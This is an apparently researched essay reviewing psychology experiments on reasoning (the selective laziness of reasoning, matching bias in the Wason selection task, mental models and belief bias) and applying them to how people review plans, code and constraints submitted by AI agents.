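People may reject a stranger's argument because it is worse than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, ruled out that explanation by having people unknowingly judge their own arguments. The 237 participants, recruited online, answered five short logic problems and gave a reason for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with their own answer and an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as the other person's, and a different answer as the participant's.

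Just under half missed the swap. Of these, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. In a second experiment with 174 people, 58% of those who missed the swap did the same. They were also fairly discerning. In the two experiments, respectively, they rejected 66% and 69% of their arguments for wrong answers, compared with 41% and 43% of their arguments for right answers.

The second experiment also measured how critical people were of their own arguments. Participants gave a quick answer to the problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Having to justify an answer did almost nothing to weed out bad ones. Only 23 of 164 participants changed theirs, and those who had been wrong were about as likely to change (17%) as those who had been right (13%).

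Trouche and colleagues weakened both experiments by leaving out the participants who noticed the swap, roughly half of the total. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly noticed, compared with 41% of those who had not, so the people who remained were weaker at the problems. The Discover magazine article *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

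Besides changing the author's name, the swap gave people a new answer to regard as their own, so they now disagreed with the argument in front of them. One of the two answers on the screen was always right, so anyone who had been wrong now saw the correct answer, perhaps for the first time. Comparing two answers may be easier than doubting one, whoever wrote them. Nobody outside the team seems to have repeated the experiment.

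Trouche and colleagues explain their results with the argumentative theory of reasoning, which Mercier and Sperber set out in *Why do humans reason?*. According to the theory, the function of reasoning is to produce and evaluate arguments between people, not to help a lone thinker find the truth. In a conversation, it makes sense to open with a fairly weak argument, because working out the best one takes effort and the listener's objections will show what needs fixing. The listener has to be more careful, because accepting a bad argument means being misled. In *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, Mercier and Heintz (2013) apply the theory to science, arguing that researchers check their own reasons only cursorily but are good at judging other people's.

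Trouche and colleagues expect people to evaluate an argument carefully mainly when they disagree with its conclusion. When people agree with the conclusion, they check the argument superficially, even if someone else wrote it. This is close to belief bias, the habit of accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable. So listeners are likely to give a colleague's argument little scrutiny when it supports something they already want.

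Distrusting the author may not help either. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect a speaker's standing to affect how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but not how they judge it for a given amount of effort. In a test they describe, people saw equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations.

### Whose plan is it?

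If the argumentative theory is right, reviewers should scrutinise an AI system's plan closely, because it is someone else's work. The approval rates in the studies of AI plans, programs and commands suggest that they don't. An advocate of the theory could reply that reviewers treat the plan as their own, or that they agree with it before they start checking.

Most of the evidence on ownership counts against the first reply. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of personal goals when a language model had written them. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), respondents said ownership came from leading the process, and that approving the output was not enough. One explained, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." People who specify a plan at length before the AI writes it may be an exception. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts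 Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they had written longer prompts. It is an open question whether feeling ownership makes people check less carefully.

The second reply is more plausible. A plan's conclusion is that its steps will get the job done, and the reviewer would like that to be true. Trouche and colleagues would then expect her to check the plan superficially, whoever wrote it.

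If authorship matters in itself, telling people that an AI system wrote something should change how they read it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each person saw one author label on all the comments, or no label, and rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5. The comments were the same whatever the label.

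| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Labels that put a human first made people much more lenient on fallacies, while the AI label made them no harsher than no label at all. The leniency applied only to fallacies, since ratings of the sound comments were about 3.8 under every label. People who saw the two human-led labels also finished about three minutes sooner, in 25 minutes on average.

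This is a problem for both replies. People were more critical of AI-written arguments than the theory predicts they would be of their own, and they were most lenient towards arguments written by other people. But unlike a reviewer with a task to finish, the participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and had no reason to want any comment to be right.

People can also think less of AI-written text without getting better at finding its flaws. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. If people mark down accurate and inaccurate text equally, they are like the reviewer in the earlier example who rejected half of her approved plans at random.

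Programmers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written in an eye-tracking study by Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. The 32 software practitioners reviewed four short files. Humans had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool, and different participants saw the same passages with and without the label. For one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent looking. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which shrinks when people read closely, did not change. Several participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but apart from the extra time, their eye movements showed no sign of it. The researchers had planted faults in the files but did not count how many the participants found, so it is not known whether the extra time was useful.

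Programmers' everyday behaviour is just as hard to interpret. Most of the 239 practitioners who answered a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a program that others can review before accepting). Yet Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-written pull requests in their data from the code-sharing site GitHub got no review at all, and that human-written ones in the same projects were more likely to get direct feedback from a person. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. Both findings can be true if programmers ignore most AI-written changes and discuss the rest at greater length. The extra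 rounds could also mean that the AI-written code was worse.

The motivational view explains what triggers scrutiny better than it explains why scrutiny is so rare. Users of Claude Code often rejected the plans it submitted, even though they had asked for them and presumably wanted the work done. The people who checked constraints for Siu and colleagues had no stake in which robots won and a financial incentive to be right, yet they were usually wrong about constraints that allowed a loss. A defender of the view can answer that wanting to be right doesn't motivate people the way wanting a particular claim to be false does. But that would explain only why these people didn't look for a losing plan, and they might have missed it even if they had looked. In *When Falsification Fails*, Garavan doubts that willingness would be enough, because trying to disprove what they believe may be beyond people's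 mental capacity in complex settings.

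## Second view: reviewers check what the text mentions

Someone who wants a rule to be false still has to think of a case that breaks it, and the wording of the rule may draw her attention elsewhere. According to the attentional view, whatever a text mentions seems relevant and other things hardly come to mind, even before the reader wants to confirm or refute anything. People who turn over the cards A and 3 to test "if A, then 3" may simply be picking the letter and number they have just read. Similarly, someone reviewing the disk-space plan would check the log files, their ages and the free space because the plan mentions them, but may not think of the fraud investigator, whom it doesn't mention.

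### Telling matching from confirmation

With the rule "if A, then 3", matching bias and confirmation bias both lead people to choose the A and 3 cards. Evans and Lynch (1973), in *Matching Bias in the Selection Task*, separated the two biases with what psychologists now call the negations method. They put a "not" in the first half of the rule, the second half, both halves or neither. Adding a "not" changes which cards would confirm or break the rule, but the rule still mentions the same letter and number, so someone who matches will still choose A and 3.

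In the rule "if A, then not 3", p is still "the letter is A", but q is now "the number is not 3". The 4 fits q and the 3 contradicts it. Someone looking for confirmation would choose A and 4, hoping to find an A paired with a number other than 3. Only an A with a 3 behind it would break the rule, so the correct choice is A and 3. Those are also the two cards the rule mentions, so someone who matches will get this rule right without reasoning any better than before.

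Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder (2008), in *Matching bias in the selection task is not eliminated by explicit negations*, gave 1,326 people on the internet one of the four rules each. The table shows which pair of cards each bias should produce, which pair is correct, and how many people chose exactly that pair. (The letters and numbers varied from person to person. A, B, 3 and 4 stand in for them.)

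| Rule | Confirmation bias | Matching bias | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 3 | A, 3 (31%) | A, 3 (31%) | A, 4 (4%) |
| If A, then not 3 | A, 4 (3%) | A, 3 (41%) | A, 3 (41%) |
| If not A, then 3 | B, 3 (11%) | A, 3 (12%) | B, 4 (12%) |
| If not A, then not 3 | B, 4 (15%) | A, 3 (18%) | B, 3 (8%) |

Adding "not" to the rule, so that it read "if A, then not 3", raised correct answers from 4% to 41%. Hardly anyone chose the A and the 4, the pair that would have confirmed the rule. If people had mainly wanted to confirm it, far more of them would have turned over the 4.

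In the last two rows, where the "not" comes in the first half of the rule, people's answers scatter and the matching pair is barely the most common choice, if at all. Matching is easier to see in choices of single cards. About 26% of people chose the not-q card when the rule didn't mention it, compared with 53% when it did. But logic also affected their choices. Under "if not A, then 3", 63% chose the B, which the rule doesn't mention but which they needed to turn over, while only 33% chose the A.

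The method can also test for confirmation bias separately from matching. Each kind of card is mentioned in two of the four rules, so averaging across the rules cancels the effect of matching. Evans and Lynch found no evidence of confirmation bias in these averages, and participants chose the correct cards most often. The data from Stahl and colleagues give much the same result, with average selection rates of 66% for p, 40% for not-q, 37% for q and 26% for not-p.

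Smaller studies don't always agree. In the doctoral thesis *Relevance and Rationalisation in the Wason Selection Task*, Lucas (2007) gave all four rules to 34 students, who chose q 43% of the time and not-q 27% of the time. Lucas took this as possible evidence of confirmation bias alongside matching, which some earlier studies had also reported. The much larger sample deserves more weight, but a weak tendency to confirm may well exist in some groups.

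### The same method with an agent's constraint

Suppose a company is trying out an agent that may send email only in test mode, where messages go to a dummy inbox. Its constraint reads "if the agent is not in test mode, then it does not send email". Every session ends with the agent either emailing its report or saving it to a file. As with the payments log, the reviewer sees half of each record and has to request the other half. The four entries she sees are *test mode*, *live mode*, *sent email* and *saved file*.

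Only an email sent from a live session breaks the constraint, so the reviewer needs the other halves of *live mode* and *sent email*. If she matches what the text mentions, she requests those of *test mode* and *sent email* instead. Checking *test mode* is a waste of time, since the constraint doesn't apply there. If she wants to confirm the constraint, she picks *live mode* and *saved file*, hoping to find a live session that ended with a saved file. Looking up *saved file* can't reveal a violation, whichever mode the agent was in. In the experiment by Stahl and colleagues, 8% of answers for the rule of this form were correct.

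The company could write the same constraint as "if the agent is in live mode, then it does not send email". Now the text mentions both of the entries she needs. This rule has the form "if A, then not 3", where the prohibition names what would violate it. A reviewer who did well with the second wording might still do badly with the first.

### Single cards or whole hypotheses

Evans originally explained matching as a judgement about each card separately. A card that shows something the rule mentions seems relevant, so people choose it. If that were all, adding "not" to the second half of the rule should make the 3 more popular whatever other cards people chose. Stahl and colleagues found that the increase depended on the other cards chosen. The number of people choosing the not-q card together with p rose from 12 to 124, while the number choosing not-q alone rose only from 10 to 21. Several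 other combinations that included not-q became rarer.

They prefer an explanation that Evans later developed with David Over. Given the rule "if A, then not 3", many people consider what they take to be its opposite, "if A, then 3", and test that in the usual way by turning over A and 3. When Stahl and colleagues added this switch to their statistical model of the task, the model fitted the data from all their experiments for the first time. They estimated that only about a quarter of people chose cards one by one.

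On this account, the wording still matters a great deal because it suggests a hypothesis to test. A reviewer who reads "the agent never emails customers" would naturally wonder about an agent that does. If a plan lists only what the agent will do, she has no such opposite to start from.

### Pointing out the unmentioned card

If people miss the right card because it doesn't seem relevant, making its relevance obvious should help. Someone testing "if A, then 3" has to realise that the 4 matters because it is a number other than 3. In *The Role of Implicit and Explicit Negation in Conditional Reasoning Bias* (1996), Evans, Clibbens and Rood removed that step by replacing the 4 with a card that described "a number which is not 3", and they did the same for the letters. Every card now mentioned a letter or number from the rule, so matching could no longer favour one card over another.

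The change removed all detectable matching bias from the selection task and greatly reduced it in a related task, in which people judge whether particular cases make a rule true or false. In the selection task, people stopped favouring the items mentioned in the text, but they were no more likely to choose the two cards that could break the rule.

Stahl and colleagues repeated the selection task with 2,616 people, following the original procedure fairly closely. Spelling out the negatives reduced matching only to about two-thirds of its usual strength. They think the earlier study was too small to detect the remaining effect. It had tested 32 people with explicit negatives, so it would have had a 19% chance of detecting the effect on the letter cards and a 34% chance on the number cards.

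However, the two studies agree about correct answers. For "if A, then 3", 20 people were right with ordinary cards and 22 with explicit ones, in groups of roughly 340. For "if A, then not 3", the number of correct answers fell from 111 to 76, presumably because fewer people reached the correct answer by matching. A combined score for choosing correct cards and avoiding incorrect ones also fell slightly, from 0.40 to 0.32.

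The wording of a rule explains much about which wrong cards people choose, but weakening its influence doesn't lead them to the right ones. This is the hardest result for the attentional view to explain. Similarly, a reviewer who sees "backup step: none" beside a plan on a review screen would probably notice the words, but might still approve the plan because she hadn't worked out what could go wrong without a backup.

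### Where people look

In 1996 Evans tried to observe attention directly by having people do the task on a computer and point the mouse at whichever card they were considering. They spent longer pointing at the cards they went on to choose, by up to 13 seconds. Evans concluded that people choose cards because the cards seem relevant, then spend the extra time finding reasons for a choice they have already made.

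Roberts (1998), in *Inspection Times and the Selection Task*, suspected that mouse position was a poor measure of how long people inspect each card. According to Lucas's account of the five experiments, Roberts argued that people can glance at a card and reject it before the mouse gets there, or become absorbed in the problem and forget to move the mouse. They also tend to hesitate before making an active choice, which adds time to the cards they select. When Roberts showed people one card at a time and made them answer yes or no to each, they no longer spent longer on the cards they selected. When he asked them to mark the cards they did not want, they spent longer on those.

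Lucas therefore used an eye tracker. The 34 students looked at each card they chose for an average of 2.16 seconds, and at each card they rejected for 0.90 seconds. They also had to point at their choices, which usually took about half a second, so the real difference is smaller than it looks. The difference appeared again in Lucas's later experiments but was always small. Ball, Lucas and Phillips (2005), in *Eye-Movements and Reasoning*, found a difference of similar size with deontic rules, which say what someone must or may do.

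People look longer at the cards they choose, but they also look at the cards they reject for nearly a second, which is plenty of time to read a single letter or number. The longer looks could also result from choosing a card rather than cause the choice.

Evans and Ball (2010), in *Do people reason on the Wason selection task?*, reanalysed eye-tracking data published by Ball, Lucas and two colleagues. People looked at the cards favoured by matching for roughly equal lengths of time whatever the rule, but chose them far more often when the logic called for it. In Lucas's figures, for example, students looked at the A for 1.42 seconds under a rule like "if A, then 3", and 88% chose it. Under "if not A, then 3", they looked at it for 1.50 seconds, and 24% chose it.

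Evans and Ball concluded that people have to attend to a card before they will choose it, but that attention alone isn't enough. This was a change of position for Evans, who had earlier argued that people think about the cards only to justify choices they have already made. If Evans and Ball are right, reading time may be a poor measure of how well someone has reviewed a plan, and the extra time that programmers spent on code labelled as AI-written may not mean that they reviewed it better.

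### Realistic rules and trained readers

Most of this evidence comes from rules about letters and numbers. *Matching Bias in Conditional Reasoning* (Evans, 1998) reviewed 25 years of research and concluded that matching was highly robust with such rules, but that realistic content generally suppressed it, for reasons nobody had explained. This seriously limits the evidence, because nearly everything an AI system submits for approval has realistic content. A reviewer who knows what backups are for may look for a session without one even if the constraint doesn't suggest it.

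The Cornell students who tested a rule about early death also looked beyond its wording when it threatened them, often choosing the card for a man who had died late. A defender of the attentional view could answer that these students were already thinking about long lives. That is plausible, but it means that a reader's own concerns, and not only the text, can make something seem relevant.

Matching also depends on the kind of rule. Roberts (2002), in *The Elusive Matching Bias Effect in the Disjunctive Selection Task*, found clear matching with rules of the form "all p have q", but the reverse with either-or rules, where people tended to choose the items that the rule did not mention. Earlier studies of either-or rules, which Lucas summarises, had found weak matching, no matching, or matching only when the rule excluded having both. A reviewer might therefore look at different items when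 checking a constraint such as "either the agent asks permission or it works on a copy" than when checking an if-then constraint. To find a violation of this either-or constraint, she should look up the sessions without permission and the sessions on original files, neither of which the constraint mentions.

*Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications* is the closest study to checking an AI system's constraints. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested 40 people from universities and software companies who knew Z, a mathematical notation for specifying what software must do. Half saw rules about coloured shapes, and the other half saw rules about realistic systems, such as a nuclear reactor or a library database. The participants worked unsupervised and had no time limit.

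The participants had to draw conclusions from rules, not choose evidence to test the rules, and each question had four possible answers. In one realistic question, the rule was that if a reactor's coolant is above its maximum temperature, then the status report is not "OK". Participants were told that the status was not "OK" and had to choose what followed about the coolant. The right answer was "nothing", because the rule allows the status to be bad for some other reason.

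The group with realistic rules got 90% right and the group with coloured shapes got 79%. These scores are good compared with those on the selection task, but on the hardest questions of the same type as the reactor example, up to 45% of people drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Vinter and colleagues report "signs" of matching bias in two kinds of invalid inference, and only in the group with coloured shapes. In *Conditional reasoning in language and logic*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997) also qualify their claim, saying that everyday errors can carry over into formal logic "under certain circumstances". Training in logic evidently doesn't eliminate the problem, but this is weak evidence that engineers show matching bias when they read realistic specifications.

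Their statistical model gives a better idea of how much the wording might matter. It uses a person's level of expertise, the type of inference and whether the rule is realistic to predict how likely she is to draw the right conclusion. In one example, a missile system specification has the rule "if the current position is not the target, then the report is Miss". Another line gives the report as Hit, so the current position must be the target. The model gives an expert a 4.4% chance of failing to draw this conclusion. If the rule instead reads "if the report is Hit, then the current position is the target", which means the same thing here, the chance falls to 0.5%. For a novice, the model's coefficients imply a fall from about 21% to 3%.

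These percentages are the model's predictions, not a count of people's answers, and the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in the data. The second wording starts from the fact the reader has just been given, which fits the attentional view, but it also removes the need to reason backwards.

### Missing steps and unstated assumptions

Participants in the selection task could see all four cards, including the ones the rule didn't mention. A reviewer can't see a step that a plan leaves out, or an assumption that it depends on but doesn't state, such as that nobody needs a log file once it is ninety days old. If people's attention follows the text, they should be especially poor at finding these omissions, but the card experiments didn't test this.

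Suppose one version of the disk-space plan copies the old files to the same disk the agent is about to wipe, and another version has no backup step. The investigator loses his files either way, but on the attentional view, more reviewers should reject the first version because it contains a line they can question. A fair experiment would also need a version with a working backup, to show how often reviewers reject a sound plan. Nobody seems to have run this comparison with AI-written plans.

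He and colleagues tested everyday plans that allow a rough comparison between missing steps and visible faults, though they did not design the plans for this purpose. The credit card plan had a missing step, while the currency and repair plans had faults that appeared in the text. People distrusted the credit card plan at least as often as the other two, which is the opposite of what the attentional view predicts. But with only three flawed plans, any difference between the tasks could explain this result, and the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw.

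People can also miss a flaw that is shown to them. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though all of it was on their screens. Some may not have read it, but the choice of words wouldn't explain that failure of attention.

The capture-the-flag constraints fit the attentional view better. A constraint lists squares and deadlines but doesn't mention the routes that obey it and still lose. People usually misjudged the constraints that allowed such a route, even though they knew one might exist. They still had to find the route themselves, just as a reviewer who notices the missing backup still has to think of a file that somebody will want back.

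## Third view: imagining a counterexample is hard

The third view holds that the hard part of reviewing is thinking of a case that breaks the rule, such as a file that somebody will want back. It comes from the theory of mental models, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues have developed over about fifty years. According to the theory, people reason with mental models, each representing one possibility in which a statement is true, and they tend to leave out whatever is false. A counterexample makes the statement false, so it doesn't come to mind with these models. The reviewer has to construct it herself, which takes memory and effort.

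### What a rule brings to mind

*Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) describes the mental models people form of a conditional rule. Someone who reads "if it rained, then it was cold" at first thinks only of the case in which it rained and was cold. With more thought, she can add the two possibilities in which it didn't rain. The table applies this to the payments constraint, "if the agent changes the payments database, then it first makes a backup".

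| Agent changed the database | Agent made a backup | Under the rule | When a reviewer represents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Possible | At once |
| No | No | Possible | With more thought |
| No | Yes | Possible | With more thought |
| Yes | No | Impossible | In none of the models |

The last row is the counterexample. Even a reviewer who represents all three possibilities must still work out the missing combination and ask whether it happened anyway. Johnson-Laird and colleagues cite evidence that children come to understand the possibilities in roughly this order, and that people with more working memory (the capacity to keep several things in mind while thinking) represent more of them.

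Most people get some reasoning problems wrong because they leave out what is false. In one problem, people read two statements about a table. The first is that either a pie or a cake is on the table, but not both. The second is that either the pie is not on the table or the cake is, but not both. Most people think the two statements could be true together. They seem to picture the cake, which appears to satisfy each statement, and forget what it rules out. But if the cake is there, the first statement requires the pie to be absent and the second requires it to be present. If the cake isn't there, the first requires the pie to be present and the second requires it to be absent.

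The number of possibilities also grows quickly. In *Mistakes in Thinking about Cognitive Science and How to Reduce Them*, Johnson-Laird calls overlooked possibilities probably the biggest single cause of human error. He points out that 100 simple claims can be true or false in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, a number more than 30 digits long. A plan that depends on only 20 yes-or-no assumptions has about a million combinations.

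Johnson-Laird also describes a method that his student Victoria Bell could teach in about two minutes. People list the possibilities that a set of statements allows, then cross out those that the facts exclude. Those who used it got 95% of inferences right and took about 15 seconds on each, while a control group got 63% right and took 24 seconds. This supports the view, because people reasoned well once they had the possibilities in front of them. But in such problems the statements determine what belongs on the list. The disk-space plan doesn't mention a fraud investigation, so a reviewer could list everything it describes and still miss the file the investigator needs.

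### Three levels of insight

In 1970, Johnson-Laird and Wason wrote a step-by-step procedure for how people choose cards in the selection task. Ragni and colleagues later turned it into a computer program based on mental models. A reviewer who followed the procedure for the payments constraint would first request the other half of *changed*. If she also read the rule backwards, as if a backup implied a change, she would add *backup made*. Her next step would depend on how well she understood the importance of cases that break the rule.

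With no insight, she stops there. With partial insight, she considers all four entries and adds any other that could confirm the rule. She adds one that could break the rule only if she finds no others that could confirm it. With complete insight, she requests only the entries that could break the rule.

| Insight | Reads the rule backwards | Entries she requests | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
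| None | No | *changed* | (1 − c)(1 − e) |
| None | Yes | *changed*, *backup made* | c(1 − e) |
| Partial | No | *changed*, *backup made* | (1 − c)e(1 − f) |
| Partial | Yes | *changed*, *backup made*, *no backup* | ce(1 − f) |
| Complete | Either | *changed*, *no backup* | ef |

Here c is the probability that someone reads the rule backwards, e is the probability that she considers all four entries, and f is the probability that she then reaches complete insight.

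Partial insight may not help. A reviewer who reads the rule only forwards will also ask to see *backup made*, which can't expose a violation. Her requests then look the same as those of someone who never considered the other entries.

This overlap makes it hard to tell where people go wrong. Two sets of values reproduce the pooled answers for abstract rules exactly. In one, about 30% of people consider all four cards, and two-thirds of those reach complete insight. In the other, 58% consider all four, and only a third of those reach it. So either most people never think about the not-q card, or most think about it but usually fail to see its purpose. In the first case, people would need someone to point out the card, and in the second, they would need help working out what it could reveal. In the eye-tracking studies, people looked even at the cards they rejected, which fits the second possibility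 slightly better, but they may have looked at a card without imagining what might be behind it.

### When people get more than one chance

People do much better in the repeated selection task, which Johnson-Laird and Wason also introduced in 1970. Participants make a series of choices between q items and not-q items, rather than one choice from four cards, and immediately see what goes with each item they choose. In the payments log, this would mean repeatedly choosing between *backup made* sessions and *no backup* sessions. Participants would find that the agent changed the database in each *backup made* session and only read it in each *no backup* session.

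In the first study, nearly everyone began with q items, but they soon realised that the not-q items mattered, and all of them went on to check every not-q item. They needed only to see the results of their own choices, so they must have had some grasp of why a counterexample matters. However, the task offered only two kinds of item, and the useful kind was always in view. A reviewer who can filter a log for sessions without a backup is in a similar position, but a reviewer who sees a single plan and makes a single decision is not.

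Wason had already found in 1969 that insight can grow in stages. His participants went through a series of exercises, such as imagining what was on the other side of a card. By the end, 31% chose the correct pair, p and not-q, while 53% chose p, q and not-q. At least 84% had therefore found not-q, the card that most people miss, but many of them also chose q, which couldn't break the rule. A reviewer at this stage would make the check that matters and an unnecessary one, which takes extra time but need not let a violation through.

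### The dispute over the meta-analysis

The full meta-analysis of 228 experiments, *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, compared the insight theory with fifteen others. Those theories attribute people's choices to formal logic, matching, rules about permission, an innate ability to detect cheats, or the information that people expect to gain from a card. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird tested three predictions of their own theory: only the four standard answers should be more common than chance (one in sixteen, or 6.25%), people should choose cards in combination, and making counterexamples more salient should produce more correct answers. They concluded that the evidence supported all three predictions and ruled out all but one of the other theories.

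The rival was the inference-guessing model of Klauer and colleagues, in which some people guess about each card separately and others draw inferences from the rule. For example, a reviewer who sees *no backup* may infer that the agent can't have changed the database, and look up the other half to check. She makes the same request as someone who imagined a violation, without having to imagine one. If many reviewers reason this way, a correct request doesn't show that the reviewer has thought of a counterexample.

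Ragni and Johnson-Laird say that the second prediction ruled out nine theories. They tested it by comparing the variety of people's answers with that of simulated answers in which each card was chosen independently. For abstract rules, the real answers had an average entropy of 1.32 bits and the simulated ones 1.42. The gap was slightly larger for everyday rules (1.51 and 1.66) and deontic rules (1.06 and 1.21).

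Kellen and Klauer objected that you can't tell from pooled answers how individuals choose. Suppose half the participants turn over each card with a probability of 80%, the other half do so with a probability of 20%, and each person decides on each card independently. Overall, participants would turn each card half the time, so if the pooled choices were independent, they would turn any given pair together 25% of the time. They would actually do so 34% of the time, which would make the cards appear to be linked.

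Ragni and Johnson-Laird replied in 2020 that they had relied on entropy, not on correlations between pairs of cards. They had also split the data from one experiment at random 10,000 times and never found a split in which the cards looked independent in both parts. Neither point fully answers the objection. Entropy also falls in the example, from 2 bits to 1.9 for a pair of cards. A random split would put keen and reluctant people in both parts, so the cards would still appear linked in each.

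The objection weakens the claim that this one test can eliminate so many theories more than it weakens the idea that people choose cards in combination, which Klauer and colleagues accept for people who reason about the rule. Kellen and Klauer also criticised the winning theory. According to their abstract, which *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* reproduces, its model is "non-identifiable", meaning that more than one set of values fits the data equally well, as with the two solutions above. Where the model doesn't fit, it predicts too many people choosing p and q, and too few choosing p alone or all three of p, q and not-q.

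Ragni and Johnson-Laird conceded that their program might need correcting, but argued that Wason's 1969 result refutes the rival model, in which people can choose p, q and not-q together only by guessing. Guesses about separate cards would have produced a much wider mix of answers than Wason found. They also pointed out that people who explain why they chose not-q tend to mention finding out whether the rule is false, which suggests that they had a counterexample in mind. But people may think of such reasons only after choosing. The abstract of Kellen and Klauer's second response, on ScienceGate's *wason selection task* page, attributes much of Ragni and Johnson-Laird's reply to "conceptual and methodological confusions".

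Johnson-Laird co-wrote both the original theory and the meta-analysis in which it performed best, so it would be unwise to treat the question as settled.

### Do people search for counterexamples?

In other experiments, people judge arguments, which tests the search for counterexamples more directly. Many of these experiments use syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises about all, some or none of a group. An argument is valid if the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, so one counterexample shows that it is invalid.

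People can find counterexamples when asked. In *Strategies in syllogistic reasoning*, Bucciarelli and Johnson-Laird asked people with no training in logic to refute conclusions by building cases that fitted the premises but not the conclusion, and found that they could.

But people may not search for counterexamples unless someone asks them to. In *Falsifying mental models*, Newstead, Handley and Buck (1999) looked for signs of this search in four experiments. A person who searches should consider more possibilities when a syllogism has several models than when it has only one. In the first experiment, participants indicated which alternative conclusions they had considered. In the other three, they drew diagrams that fitted the premises. The researchers found no evidence that people constructed more models when a syllogism had several, and people who constructed more were not more accurate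 overall. They concluded that people may not routinely try to falsify their conclusions. The diagrams may have missed possibilities that people considered but didn't draw, but they don't support the idea that people routinely search.

In *The Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning*, Neth and Johnson-Laird (1999) got a different result with different arguments. They asked 20 Princeton students to think aloud while judging eight arguments, five of them invalid. In one of the invalid arguments, more than half of a group of visitors speak English, more than half speak French and more than half speak German, so at least one visitor must speak all three. A group of three visitors refutes this if one speaks English and French, another speaks French and German, and the third speaks English and German. Two of the three then speak each language, but nobody speaks all of them.

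Every student produced at least one counterexample. The students called an argument invalid 69 times and were right 62 times. They gave a counterexample in 58% of those 69 cases and said that one was possible in another 10%. Each of the 20 students judged five invalid arguments, so the 62 correct rejections give a hit rate of 62%. The students also judged valid arguments 60 times and mistakenly rejected seven, a false-alarm rate of about 12%. They could clearly tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but they still accepted 38% of the invalid ones while thinking aloud with pen and paper. Arguments with three premises were the hardest, and the students judged only 48% of those correctly.

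Johnson-Laird and Hasson (2003) asked people to justify their judgements of arguments built from words such as "if" and "or". Participants used counterexamples more than any other strategy. They were more likely to use them against conclusions that were consistent with the premises but didn't follow from them than against conclusions that contradicted the premises. This is encouraging because most flawed plans could succeed, and a reviewer has to notice that they might not.

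The kind of task may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Neth and Johnson-Laird suggest that people may search more readily when they evaluate a conclusion someone has given them than when they draw their own. A reviewer should have this advantage because she is evaluating a plan, but she has to find a case that could really arise, whereas the Princeton students could invent whatever visitors they liked. To find one, she needs to know something about the files, the people who use them and the system the agent will change. In *Counterexample availability*, Santamaria, Byrne and Espino acknowledge that not much is known about how people search, and suggest that some failures reflect limits on how many models people can keep in mind.

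### Believable conclusions

People's existing beliefs may determine whether they search for a counterexample at all. In the argument "all whales are mammals, and some mammals live on land, so some whales live on land", most readers would see at once that the mammals on land need not include any whales. Replacing "live on land" with "live in the sea" makes the conclusion true, but the argument is just as bad, because the premises don't rule out that the only mammals in the sea are seals and dolphins. Someone who accepts the second argument because she agrees with its conclusion shows belief bias.

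Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) studied belief bias by combining valid and invalid syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. People took some account of logic, but they accepted most of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions and very few of those with unbelievable ones. Validity affected their judgments more when the conclusion was unbelievable. One explanation, called selective scrutiny, is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it.

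*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compared this with another explanation. People may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and so fall back on their beliefs when the premises leave the matter open, as in both arguments about whales. If so, believability should not change the effect of logic when the premises settle the matter. Two experiments confirmed this prediction. That result is hard to explain if people skip the logic whenever they like the conclusion.

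The result also fits a version of mental-model theory that a third experiment strongly supported. In this version, people begin with one model of the premises. If the conclusion is true in that model and believable, they accept it. If it is true in the model but unbelievable, they look for another model in which it is false. When the premises either prove the conclusion or rule it out, one model is enough to judge it.

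A reviewer reading the disk-space plan would first imagine that the agent deletes the old files, the disk has more room and everyone carries on working. That outcome is believable, so she would stop there. If the plan had promised to free half the disk without deleting anything anyone would ever want, she might have doubted it enough to look for the investigator's file. On this account, a plausible plan is dangerous because the reviewer stops searching early, and if she kept searching she would get better at telling flawed plans from sound ones.

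Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) proposed instead that believability affects people's willingness to say "valid" but not their accuracy. Suppose valid arguments feel more convincing than invalid ones by one standard deviation on average, and a person says "valid" whenever an argument feels convincing enough. If she sets a low bar for believable conclusions, she might accept 98% of valid arguments and 84% of invalid ones. If she sets a higher bar for unbelievable conclusions, she might accept 69% and 31%. The gap grows from 14 to 38 percentage points, so logic seems to matter more for unbelievable conclusions, even though her ability to tell valid from invalid arguments is the same.

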